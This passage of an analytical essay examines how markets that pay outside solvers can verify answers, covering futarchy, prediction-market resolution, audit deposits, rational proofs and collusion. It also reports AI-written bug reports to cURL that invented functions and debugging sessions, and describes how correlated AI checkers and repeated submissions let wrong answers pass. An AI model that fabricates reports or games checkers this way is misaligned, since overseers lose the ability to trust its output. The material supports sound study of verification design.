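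*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point on LessWrong in 2015. In its example, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush is installed as president, but learning which of them *won the election* changes the estimate.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects generally to futarchy, the use of conditional markets to make decisions, because market prices can reflect correlations rather than the effects of a decision. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but much of the difference exists because they are also richer, thinner and healthier. A market on whether someone will die that cancels its bets unless the person has high vitamin D would reproduce that misleading figure. If Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, traders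 might infer that the chair had come to hate Musk and would damage the company in other ways. Tesla's share price conditional on the firing could therefore be low even if the firing itself would help.

Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that this problem can remain even if the organiser commits to following the market, which keeps private motives out of the choice. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

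Coin A is slightly better, but B's contracts are more attractive if somebody may discover the truth about B before the market closes. If B turns out to always land heads, its price will rise and the buyer will win. If it turns out to always land tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, with the truth due to come out 24 hours before the close, traders bid B far above A.

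By the close, though, everybody knew which kind of coin B was, and the prices were right. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth. Either event is equally likely to come first. If x is the price of B before the truth comes out, a buyer breaks even when

½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0,

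which gives x ≈ 0.74. So if the market closes first, it chooses B at 74 cents over A at 60. Here the mistake costs only one percentage point, but the same calculation shows that even a trick coin with a 43% chance of being always-heads would narrowly outbid the 60% coin.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agreed that prices are badly biased in both versions and that following them naively would be a mistake. Hanson's objection was that both depend on a particular sequence, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone makes the decision. Hanson had warned against this sequence since the 1990s, and recommends several ways to avoid it:

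- Let the market decide directly, or let people who know the decision-maker's private information trade.
- Announce the time of the decision just before it happens, and use prices from a short period.
- If the time is uncertain, hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

In the last version of the coin market, traders would price A, B and waiting each day. No news could arrive between a trade and a decision to flip a coin, so B would be worth 59 cents, just below A's 60. Waiting would be worth about 84 cents if the truth about B were sure to come out before the flip, because the organiser could then flip B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't. So traders would favour waiting, and A would win only if the organiser had to choose a coin at once. This solves the coin example, but the mayor's case is harder because the city has to get the budget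 out of the mayor's office and reflected in the prices before anyone decides.

Dynomight also proved that, as long as low prices cancel the bets, no change in the payouts can force traders to bid their true estimates. Two traders may agree about everything that could happen after a high price but disagree about what would have happened after a low one. They face the same possible payments, so they will bid the same amount even though their estimates differ.

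One commenter argued that the bias affects mainly options that traders don't expect to win. If amputating a leg is the right cancer treatment only for the 1% of patients with certain scan results, someone may buy that option cheaply before the scans, expecting a refund. But they will want to sell as soon as the price is high enough to trigger an amputation. So the market could rank the best option first even if the other prices were wrong. That seems right when no more news is coming, but the ranking can also fail when news may arrive before the market closes, as in the example where a coin is priced above a better one.

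The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically. When Dynomight asked whether market prices converge on the effect of a choice, Hanson replied that they converge on the estimate that wins bets, and that this is also the estimate to use for decisions. Those two estimates would be the same under Hanson's conditions. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is more pessimistic, arguing that bad policies harm an organisation while traders profit by betting on its underlying prospects.

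### Someone has to read the result

Settling a bet requires a record of what happened. For the ambulances, this might be a log in which crews record their own arrival times. Crews who press the button at the end of the street, before they reach the patient, will improve the recorded times without arriving any sooner. A trader who can influence the log can win bets that way instead of by forecasting.

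Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, settles its contracts through a system called UMA, which is described in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Someone puts down a deposit and states the outcome. If nobody objects within a period of two hours to two days, the statement stands. About 1.5% of statements are disputed. People who hold UMA's tokens vote on these, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens. Buying enough tokens to control the vote is supposed to cost more than anyone could gain from it.

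But the vote also determines which answer counts as wrong. The penalty therefore discourages small holders from voting against the majority regardless of the facts, and it doesn't deter a holder large enough to decide the vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) notes that a small group can sway the outcome if voting power is concentrated or few people take part.

In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April settled as "yes", although no deal had been confirmed. Malwa (2025), writing for CoinDesk, reported that many users suspected a "whale", a holder with enough UMA tokens to influence the vote that settled the market. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon but stood by the voting process. It refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure, and it promised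 clearer rules. The two countries signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

Traders who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money. In a futarchy, the damage would go further, because traders who expected a false reading would bet on it. If they thought a large token holder owned land at site B, they would raise the price of B, D, F before the city had built anything.

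### Trials with real grants

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, ran one of the larger trials from March to June 2025. Its usual Grants Council and a futarchy market each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants of 100,000 OP, the network's currency. The measure was growth over 84 days in *total value locked* (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people had deposited with a project. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people traded with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

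The market and the Council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. The market's five gained about $32.5 million more in total than the Council's, mostly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point below the cutoff. The market also picked the worst performer in either group. Since the picks differed by only three projects on each side, this is hardly evidence that one method is better.

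The forecasts were far too high. The market predicted about $239 million of growth for its five choices, but the actual figure was about $31 million, according to a reply to the findings. Play money probably contributed, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating, and projects had a reason to push up their own prices. Both methods ranked Rocket Pool first or second, but its TVL stayed at zero, apparently because people had confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of its token elsewhere.

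The Council disputed the comparison in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, objecting that it had been asked to guess market movements without knowing how the projects would use their grants. It also noted that Balancer & Beets had lost value when measured in ETH. Optimism's organisers replied on the forum that the Council had been free to run its normal application process.

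A more basic weakness is that traders estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, rather than how much of that growth the grant would cause. The highest estimates won, so a project that would grow by $40 million without a grant and $41 million with one would beat a project that would grow by $20 million with a grant and not at all without one. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested whether the grants had made a difference by comparing projects on either side of the cutoff, where fifth and sixth place had almost identical forecasts. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth.

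In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, had traders forecast how a $100,000 grant would affect each of four competing lending services. They forecast each service's total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets deposited in it, both with and without the grant. The grant went to the service with the largest forecast difference. *Case Study* (Geer, 2025), the Foundation's own account, reports that 29 people traded more than $70,000 over five days and that the winner, Morpho, reached a 30-day average TVL of $207 million, 11.8% above expectations. Nobody can say how much of that the grant caused, because nobody could observe what Morpho's TVL would have been without it.

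Insiders also influenced the Uniswap market more than the Foundation expected, and it plans to limit their influence next time. Hanson advises letting insiders trade, because their information removes the bias in the prices. But when the people who know most also stand to receive the grant, it can be worth more to them than they lose on a false bet, as in Deep Funding's market. In that case, using insiders' information conflicts with limiting their influence.

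MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used futarchy to make its own decisions. Traders price its token in two markets, one where trades take effect only if a proposal passes and one where they take effect only if it fails. A higher price in the first market counts in the proposal's favour. Adoption has been slow. In *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, MetaDAO's founder told Blockworks that having to learn how the system works had put off more people than expected.

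The founder also recounts a failed attempt at manipulation in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and used $250,000 to make the proposal look valuable, partly by buying in the "pass" market. Other traders bet against it, and the proposal failed. This is encouraging, but Hawkins didn't necessarily lose the $250,000. When a proposal fails, the market reverses all the "pass" trades, so that part of an unsuccessful attack costs little and the attacker can try again.

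*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several other ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that a futarchy based on token prices can't yet be both secure and open to every proposal, because keeping it secure still requires trusted reviewers to screen proposals or judge when a proposer deserves a penalty.

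## Paying solvers so that honest work is their best choice

If a failed attack costs little, the attacker can try again, so a solver market should make wrong answers expensive. One way is to require a deposit with every answer and keep it if a check finds the answer wrong. The buyer then only has to check often enough that cheating loses money on average.

Suppose the city needs driving times for 1,000 routes and pays $20 for each. Driving a route costs a solver $10 in time and fuel, while inventing a plausible figure costs nothing. The solver puts down a $180 deposit with each answer. After the figures arrive, the city picks some routes at random and drives them itself. If a checked figure is wrong, the solver loses both the payment and the deposit.

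### How often to check

Let c be what a solver saves by cheating, w the payment, D the deposit and p the probability that the city checks a given answer. An honest solver makes w − c. A cheating solver makes w if the city doesn't check and loses D if it does, for an average of

(1 − p)w − pD = w − p(w + D).

Honesty pays at least as well when p(w + D) ≥ c, or

p ≥ c / (w + D).

In the example this is 10 / (20 + 180) = 5%, so the city has to drive 50 of the 1,000 routes. Timing a route takes the city as much work as it takes the solver, so a single route has no verification gap, but the city still does only 5% of the driving. Without the deposit, it would have to drive half the routes.

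Real audits make mistakes, especially when traffic varies. If an audit catches a share d of wrong figures and wrongly condemns a share f of right ones, the condition becomes

p ≥ c / ((d − f)(w + D)).

With d = 80% and f = 10%, the city has to check about 7% of routes. An honest solver then loses an average of $1.43 per route to mistaken verdicts, out of a profit of $10. A larger deposit would let the city check less, but it would also raise the cost of each mistaken verdict and exclude solvers who don't have the money.

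### When a wrong answer is worth more than the payment

So far, the solver gains from cheating only by avoiding work. Now suppose the solver owns the land at site D and gains a further G if the city builds there because of false driving times.

If the city audits after it has bought the land, the solver keeps G even when the audit exposes the lie. The condition becomes

p ≥ (c + G) / (w + D).

With the same payment and deposit, the right-hand side exceeds 1 when G exceeds $190. No audit rate is then high enough, because cheating is profitable even if the city is certain to discover it.

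Auditing *before* the purchase helps, because a solver who fails the audit also loses G. The required audit rate is then (c + G) / (w + D + G), which is always below 1. But the rate is already 98% for a gain of $10,000, and the formula assumes that audits catch every wrong figure. If they miss one in five, the chance of catching a lie can't exceed 80%, and cheating is again the solver's better choice once G is above $750.

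This matters most for important decisions, because G grows with the stakes while w and D are limited by what people can afford. If a solver could gain $1 million by cheating and the city audited 5% of answers after the fact, the city would need a deposit of about $20 million to deter it, which few honest solvers could put up. Random audits are therefore enough for routine work but not for the decision about where to build. The city should check every figure that decision depends on before it signs anything.

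### Paying for a number that nobody checks

Payments can sometimes replace the check. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) designed schemes in which the checker never finds out whether the answer is right, but the solver earns the most on average by telling the truth.

Suppose a map has 30 sites, which allow about a billion plans, and the city wants to know what share of them reach every district. The solver reports a share q. The city tosses a coin for each site to pick one random plan, then looks up whether that plan reaches every district. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The solver receives

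prize × (1 − (q − y)²).

This is the quadratic penalty for forecasts again, with a random plan in place of a future event, so the solver does best by reporting the true share. An error of e costs it e² of the prize on average. For a prize of $1,000 and a true share of 30%:

| Reported share | Average payment |
|---|---|
| 30% | $790 |
| 30.1% | $789.999 |
| 40% | $780 |
| 50% | $750 |

The solver sends one number and the city checks one plan, whereas the sum-check protocol would take 30 rounds to confirm the same count. Azar and Micali proved that a single message is enough for any question about how many certificates a fast program would accept.

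The second row shows the scheme's weakness. An error of 0.001 costs the solver only a millionth of the prize, or a tenth of a cent. A lazy solver could test 1,000 random plans instead of counting all billion and lose 21 cents on average. The city could also do that sampling itself and save the prize. The scheme is even weaker for a claim that no plan works. If exactly one plan in a billion works and the solver reports zero, the expected loss is about a billionth of a billionth of the prize.

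Later papers measure this weakness with the *utility gap*. In Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, a scheme with a total budget of 1 has a utility gap of u if any strategy that leads the checker to a wrong answer loses more than 1/u on average, compared with the best strategy. A smaller u is therefore a stronger guarantee. With a budget of B, the loss is B/u, so a solver who can save c by guessing will do the work if

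B ≥ u × c.

If the city needs to know the share to within 0.001, u is a million, and motivating $10 of work would take a $10 million prize. An outside gain adds to c here too.

Chen and colleagues showed that several solvers can provide a much stronger guarantee, with a loss that doesn't shrink as the problem grows. The checker compares their answers and needs only two solvers and three rounds of messages. But the solvers must be unable to communicate once the questions begin, which is hard to enforce among strangers on the internet. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) gives conditions for turning a payment scheme into an ordinary proof that the checker accepts or rejects. Roughly, the average payments for true and false claims must be far enough apart. So when a payment scheme gives solvers a strong reason to be honest, the city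 may be able to turn it into an actual check.

### When rivals bring out the facts

A solver who owns land at site D might give correct driving times but keep quiet about flooding. The usual remedy is to let the other landowners speak. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this competition reveals everything the decision-maker needs to know. They assumed the facts are verifiable, meaning people can withhold them but can't falsify them.

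Sometimes a site's owner will reveal what they know even without a rival. Suppose an engineer has graded site D from 1 to 5 for flood safety, and only the site's owner has the certificate showing the grade. An owner with a 5 will show it. The city can then infer from silence that the grade is at most 4, so an owner with a 4 will show it too, and so on down the scale. Only an owner with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so the city can infer that a silent owner has a 1.

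This works because the city knows that the certificate exists, that the owner has seen the grade and that the owner wants to sell. If nobody at the city has thought about floods, they won't be suspicious when an owner doesn't mention them. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally solve the problem for such an uninformed or unsophisticated decision-maker, though it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica put the condition more simply, saying that somebody must want the facts known, whatever they are. If all six sites flood, none of their owners wants to mention it. The city therefore needs someone who gains from finding a fault in *any* plan, such as a challenger who earns a bounty for each fault.

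### A simple rule for accepting proposals

Even if the city knows all the facts about a proposed plan, it doesn't know which better plans the solver left out. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculated how much value the city can lose this way. In their main model, a solver looks at n plans, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes whichever one it likes. The city can't pay the solver or see the other plans. It can only accept or reject the proposal, and if it rejects, neither side gains anything. But it knows n and the distribution, and it can tell exactly what the proposed plan is worth to it.

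The city announces that it will accept any plan worth more than a threshold θ, which it sets so that there is a 50% chance that at least one of the n plans passes. On average, this gets the city at least half of what it would get by choosing the best of the n plans itself, however badly the solver's interests conflict with its own. The argument has two parts (leaving aside ties):

1. Half the time, some plan passes, and the solver proposes one because a rejection is worth nothing. That gives the city an average of at least θ/2.
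2. For any particular plan, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the *other* plans passes. If this plan passes, the solver then has to propose it. So the city also gets at least half of the total amount by which plans exceed θ.

The best plan can't be worth more than θ plus that total amount, so the two parts add up to at least half the best plan's average value.

Suppose a solver considers ten plans, each of which would save the city between nothing and $10 million, with every amount equally likely. The best of the ten saves $9.1 million on average. A solver with exactly opposite interests would propose the worst, which saves $0.9 million on average. The 50% threshold is $9.3 million, and with it the city saves at least $4.7 million on average. A threshold of $8 million works better because at least one plan passes it 89% of the time, so the city saves at least $7.1 million on average.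 Half of the best plan's average savings is a minimum that holds for every distribution, and a city that knows its distribution can often improve on it.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee to 63% if a plan's value to the solver is unrelated to its value to the city. They also suggest that knowing how hard the solver searched matters more than knowing how much it stands to gain. That is a problem for an open market, where a solver can easily exaggerate its effort. If the solver in the example looked at only two plans, there would be a 64% chance that neither passed the $8 million threshold. If the city overlooks flooding, it will misjudge what a plan is worth, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

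### A flood of reports

The audit condition also assumes that the city has the resources to carry out its audits. The free software project cURL, whose code transfers data in perhaps thirty billion installations, faced this problem when submissions came to take almost no effort to produce. From April 2019 to January 2026, the project offered money for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded cURL and is still a lead developer, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

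At first, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025, with many reports written by AI, the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. Seven people shared this work, and several of them could spend hours to days assessing one report, as Stenberg described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). One report in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), cited a function that doesn't exist and a debugging session that never happened.

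People had a financial reason to send them. If the prize is $1,000 and a submission costs $1, anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success is worth submitting. A $50 fee, refunded for successful reports, would raise that threshold to about 1 in 20. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and disputes create work, and because it would deter some people with real findings.

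Ending the bounty reduced the flood of reports for only a few weeks. When *The pressure* came out later in 2026, more than one report was arriving per day, about twice the 2025 rate, although nobody could earn a reward. For a stretch in October, about ten arrived per day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026.

These reports were also much better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring. Most reports now describe a real problem, and many include a program that triggers it, but the problem is often too minor to count as a vulnerability.

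The clearest figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent cURL 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team's initial verdicts were:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The reports are 91% accurate about whether something needs fixing, but only 11% accurate about whether it endangers users. A machine can run the program that triggers a bug, but a person still has to judge whether anyone would use cURL that way. If the team had followed the advice in the "completely wrong" report, they would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

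Since 26 October, cURL has handled vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public, in the hope that more people will share the checking. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

### Checking as the scarce resource

If each check costs k and a share r of submissions is right, the buyer spends k/r on checking for every right answer. At $200 per check, that is about $1,300 when 15% of submissions are right and $4,000 when 5% are. Cheaper solvers don't reduce k, and they may reduce r by making weak answers worth submitting.

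Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on a similar comparison. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work by these two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
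|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Their main concern is the runaway risk zone, where a company can profit by using unverified work because other people bear much of the risk. They also argue that the supply of human checkers will shrink, because companies first automate the routine work that teaches young people to recognise bad work. Meanwhile, experienced staff produce the data that trains their replacements.

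Using AI to check AI can save money, but it can also create false confidence. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray summarises the argument that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

This model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large any of these effects are, though cURL's experience fits it well. Catalini and colleagues tie the cost of checking to people, but a program can check a long proof without any human reading it, and faster computers make such checks cheaper too. Their argument therefore applies best to questions that need human judgement, and it gives buyers a good reason to ask for certificates wherever they can.

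### False names and collusion

cURL tried to keep careless reporters out before it ended the bounty. As LWN reported, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. Banning them didn't work well either, because anyone could open a new account the next day.

Solvers can evade any penalty attached to a name by opening another account. They can evade limits per person the same way. cURL allows each contributor only two open proposed code changes, but someone with five accounts can have ten. A deposit for each *answer* avoids this problem, since answering under fifty names requires fifty deposits. Dividing a prize by blend weights, as in distilled human judgement, removes the gain from submitting exact copies but not altered ones. A market operator can also look for groups of new accounts that submit similar work or draw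 on the same source of money, though careful cheats will avoid both.

False names are more dangerous when the market relies on solvers to check each other. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) gives a small graph-colouring example that works equally well for ambulance stations. The first solver either submits a plan with three stations or says that none exists, in which case it gets $1. If it submits a plan, the second solver either approves it or names a district it misses. The checker only has to look up the named district.

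| What happens | First solver | Second solver |
|---|---|---|
| First says that no plan exists | $1 | – |
| Second approves the plan | $2 | $1 |
| Second names a district the plan misses | $0 | $2 |
| Second names a district the plan reaches | $2 | $0 |

The second solver does best by approving good plans and exposing bad ones. Knowing this, the first solver submits a plan only if it is good. But if one person controls both accounts, a false plan earns them $3 in total, compared with $1 for honestly saying that no plan exists. The scheme therefore needs independent solvers, as refereed delegation does. Also, nobody checks the answer "no plan exists", so a first solver who would have to spend more than $1 to find a plan will give that answer instead.

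Collusion can look just like honesty, since in both cases the second solver approves everything. The city can tell them apart by occasionally submitting a bad plan of its own under another name. A solver who approves that plan is either colluding or failing to check plans.

### Checkers who stop looking

If every solver is honest, every check ends in "accepted", so even an honest checker has a reason to write "accepted" without doing the work. *It Takes Two* (2024) gives a short proof of this for blockchains. When the solver and all the other checkers are honest, any one checker can skip the check, get the same result, and avoid the work. So no payment scheme can make honest solving and honest checking everyone's best choice at the same time, unless something changes what the checkers see.

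In the driving-times example, suppose independent checkers drive the routes at a cost of $10 per route and receive the forfeited $180 for every wrong figure they find. Checking covers its cost only if at least 1 in 18 figures (10/180) is wrong. Honest behaviour by everyone is therefore not a stable outcome, because when errors are rarer than that, the checkers stop checking, solvers notice, and cheating increases until checking covers its cost again.

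The city can fix this by planting errors. It measures some routes itself and mixes in enough wrong figures that about 6% of what checkers see is wrong, even if every solver is honest. It pays the same $180 for finding a planted error, which averages about $11 per check, roughly the cost of the work. The planted errors must look like real ones, since a checker who can recognise them will check only those. They also help the city spot idle checkers, who are otherwise hard to detect because a high approval rate could just mean that the answers are good.

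### A market that trades real money

CoW Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading service, runs a solver competition that uses several of these ideas. Traders sign messages stating what they want to exchange and on what conditions. CoW Protocol groups these orders into batches, and solvers look for the best way to carry them out. They first try to match traders with each other, then fill the remaining orders through other exchanges.

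Under an older version of CoW Protocol's rules, *Solver Auction and Rewards*, each solver commits to a solution and a score, and the solver with the highest score wins the right to carry out the trades. The reward works much like a second-price auction, in which the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Rewards in the current system can also be negative, so a solver can lose money.

Some rules are mechanical, but the most important one for traders is not. Traders must get a price at least about as good as they would get elsewhere. CoW Protocol usually counts a trade as a violation if any of a set of reference exchanges would have given a better price. *CIP-11*, the proposal that introduced this approach, explained that the written rules didn't guarantee fair solutions. It suggested checking completed trades and taking money from the deposits of solvers who broke the unwritten rules.

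CoW Protocol's *competition rules* describe monitoring tools that check every completed settlement and flag suspicious ones. Under the *ebbo rules*, a solver that gave a trader an unfair price has 72 hours to reimburse the trader. If it doesn't, the organisers exclude it from the competition and begin the process of taking its deposit. The organisation that governs the protocol may also choose to penalise systematic violations.

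*Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a post on the protocol's forum, acknowledges that some past settlements broke the rule, for example because of how solutions divided the gains among traders. Suppose the score is the traders' total gain compared with prices elsewhere. A solution that gains one trader $30 and costs another $5 scores 25, so it beats a solution that gains each of them $12, which scores 24, although only the second is fair to both. The winning solver may have done exactly what the score rewarded, in which case the fault is in the specification.

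Checking every settlement makes the audit probability close to 1, at least for violations that the tools can recognise. Deposits can then deter a solver from making an unfair trade if it would lose more than it gained. The market can also check trades after they settle, because a solver can repay a trader who got a bad price.

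## Estimating how often an accepted answer is wrong

A solver can repay a trader for a wrong answer, but an ambulance station is hard to move, so the city needs to know before it builds how likely an accepted plan is to be wrong. That probability depends on both the checker's error rates and the share of submitted plans that are right.

Take a question so hard that only one submission in 1,000 is right. The checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, which sounds reliable. Out of 100,000 submissions, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The checker accepts 95 of the right ones and 999 of the wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is

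95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

In general, let p be the share of submissions that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule gives

chance that an accepted answer is right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

When right answers are rare, f matters much more than t. Accepting every right answer would leave the chance that an accepted answer is right at about 9%, while cutting f to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The share of submissions that are right, p, matters just as much. With the original checker, an accepted answer is right 94% of the time if p is 15%, and 83% of the time if p is 5%. So a deposit that keeps out careless entries makes accepted answers more reliable even if the checker stays the same.

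A single accuracy figure can hide a bad f, as with the imaginary checker that called every proof step correct. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), AI models checked answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking mistake were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, and nearly all the risk was of accepting wrong answers.

### What a second check adds

The city could send accepted answers through a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make mistakes independently, about 90 of the 95 right answers and 10 of the 999 wrong ones pass the second check, so 90% of the answers that pass are right.

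Now suppose that 0.5% of wrong answers pass every check, perhaps because all the checks use the same outdated travel table. Each check still accepts 1% of wrong answers overall, so the first one performs exactly as before. But about 500 of the 999 wrong answers that passed it will pass all the others too.

| Checks passed | Right answers left | Wrong answers left (independent) | Share right | Wrong answers left (shared error) | Share right |
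|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 999 | 9% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 502 | 15% |
| 3 | 86 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 500 | 15% |
| 10 | 60 | almost none | almost 100% | 500 | 11% |

With the shared error, extra checks soon do harm, because they keep rejecting right answers and can't remove the 500 wrong ones. Even checks that never rejected a right answer would run into a ceiling. If s is the share of wrong answers that fool every check, the ceiling is

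p / (p + (1 − p)·s) = 100 / (100 + 499.5) ≈ 17%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives this ceiling and also studies a milder case, in which some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. The wrong answers that survive several checks tend to be the harder ones, so each new check removes a smaller fraction of those that remain. In Han's example, half the answers are right, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, about 6 in a million accepted answers would be wrong after ten checks. With the correlation, 1.8% are wrong, which is about 3,000 times as many.

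### How far AI models share their errors

Han's numbers come from a model of checking, but real AI systems do make many of the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. One pair from two companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. A city that hired both as independent checkers would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

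For two checks with false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of wrong answers that fool both as

f₁f₂ + ρ·√(f₁(1 − f₁))·√(f₂(1 − f₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 1%, the first term is only 0.01%, so the second dominates even when ρ is small. A correlation of 0.1 lets through eleven times as many wrong answers as independence would. In the example above, that alone cuts the 90% after two checks to 45%.

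Combining models from different families did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 models, judging each claim from the model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. Part of the reason is that each model made many errors, so many would have overlapped by chance. Mixing might help more with accurate checkers. If the same correlations held at error rates of 1%, mixing would raise the share of right answers after two checks from 20% to 25%, still far below 90%.

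Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula that discounted repeated answers from one juror then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. (Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as right, so on some of these pairs the models may have had a reasonable minority view.)

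In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Variety therefore helps more among solvers than among voters, because a market needs only one right submission if its checker can recognise it. For checkers, a different source of evidence probably helps more than another model, since someone who drives the route can catch an error that every reader of the travel table would miss.

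### Many attempts at one checker

A solver doesn't need to understand a checker to get past it. If the false acceptance rate is f and a solver submits n independent wrong answers, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is one in 1,000 and n is 1,000, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With 51 attempts, it is about 5%. The chance would be lower if the 1,000 answers were near-copies of each other, since they would mostly pass or fail together, and higher if the solver learned from each rejection.

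If the checker is a public program, the solver can make all 1,000 attempts in private and submit only the one that passes, so the city sees a single submission and no failures. This is a drawback of the public rules that make a market credibly neutral.

Honest solvers create the same problem when they keep trying until something passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave early evidence of this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had AI models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much fuller set of tests to see which accepted programs worked. Even with unlimited retries, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. This is because the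 problems that take many attempts are the ones on which right answers are rare, so by Bayes' rule, an answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

In that study, the programs that passed were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the released programs and found what seems to be the opposite: the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The findings can both be true because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. If the weak solver is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and every right program passes, then about 12% of the weak solver's accepted programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong solver's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong solver's mistakes, but it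 makes far fewer of them.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 solvers with 15 AI checkers and found that weaker solvers' wrong answers were easier to reject because they more often contained contradictions or other visible errors. If this year's solvers are stronger than last year's, a city that tested its checker on last year's mistakes could badly underestimate how often the checker accepts a wrong answer now.

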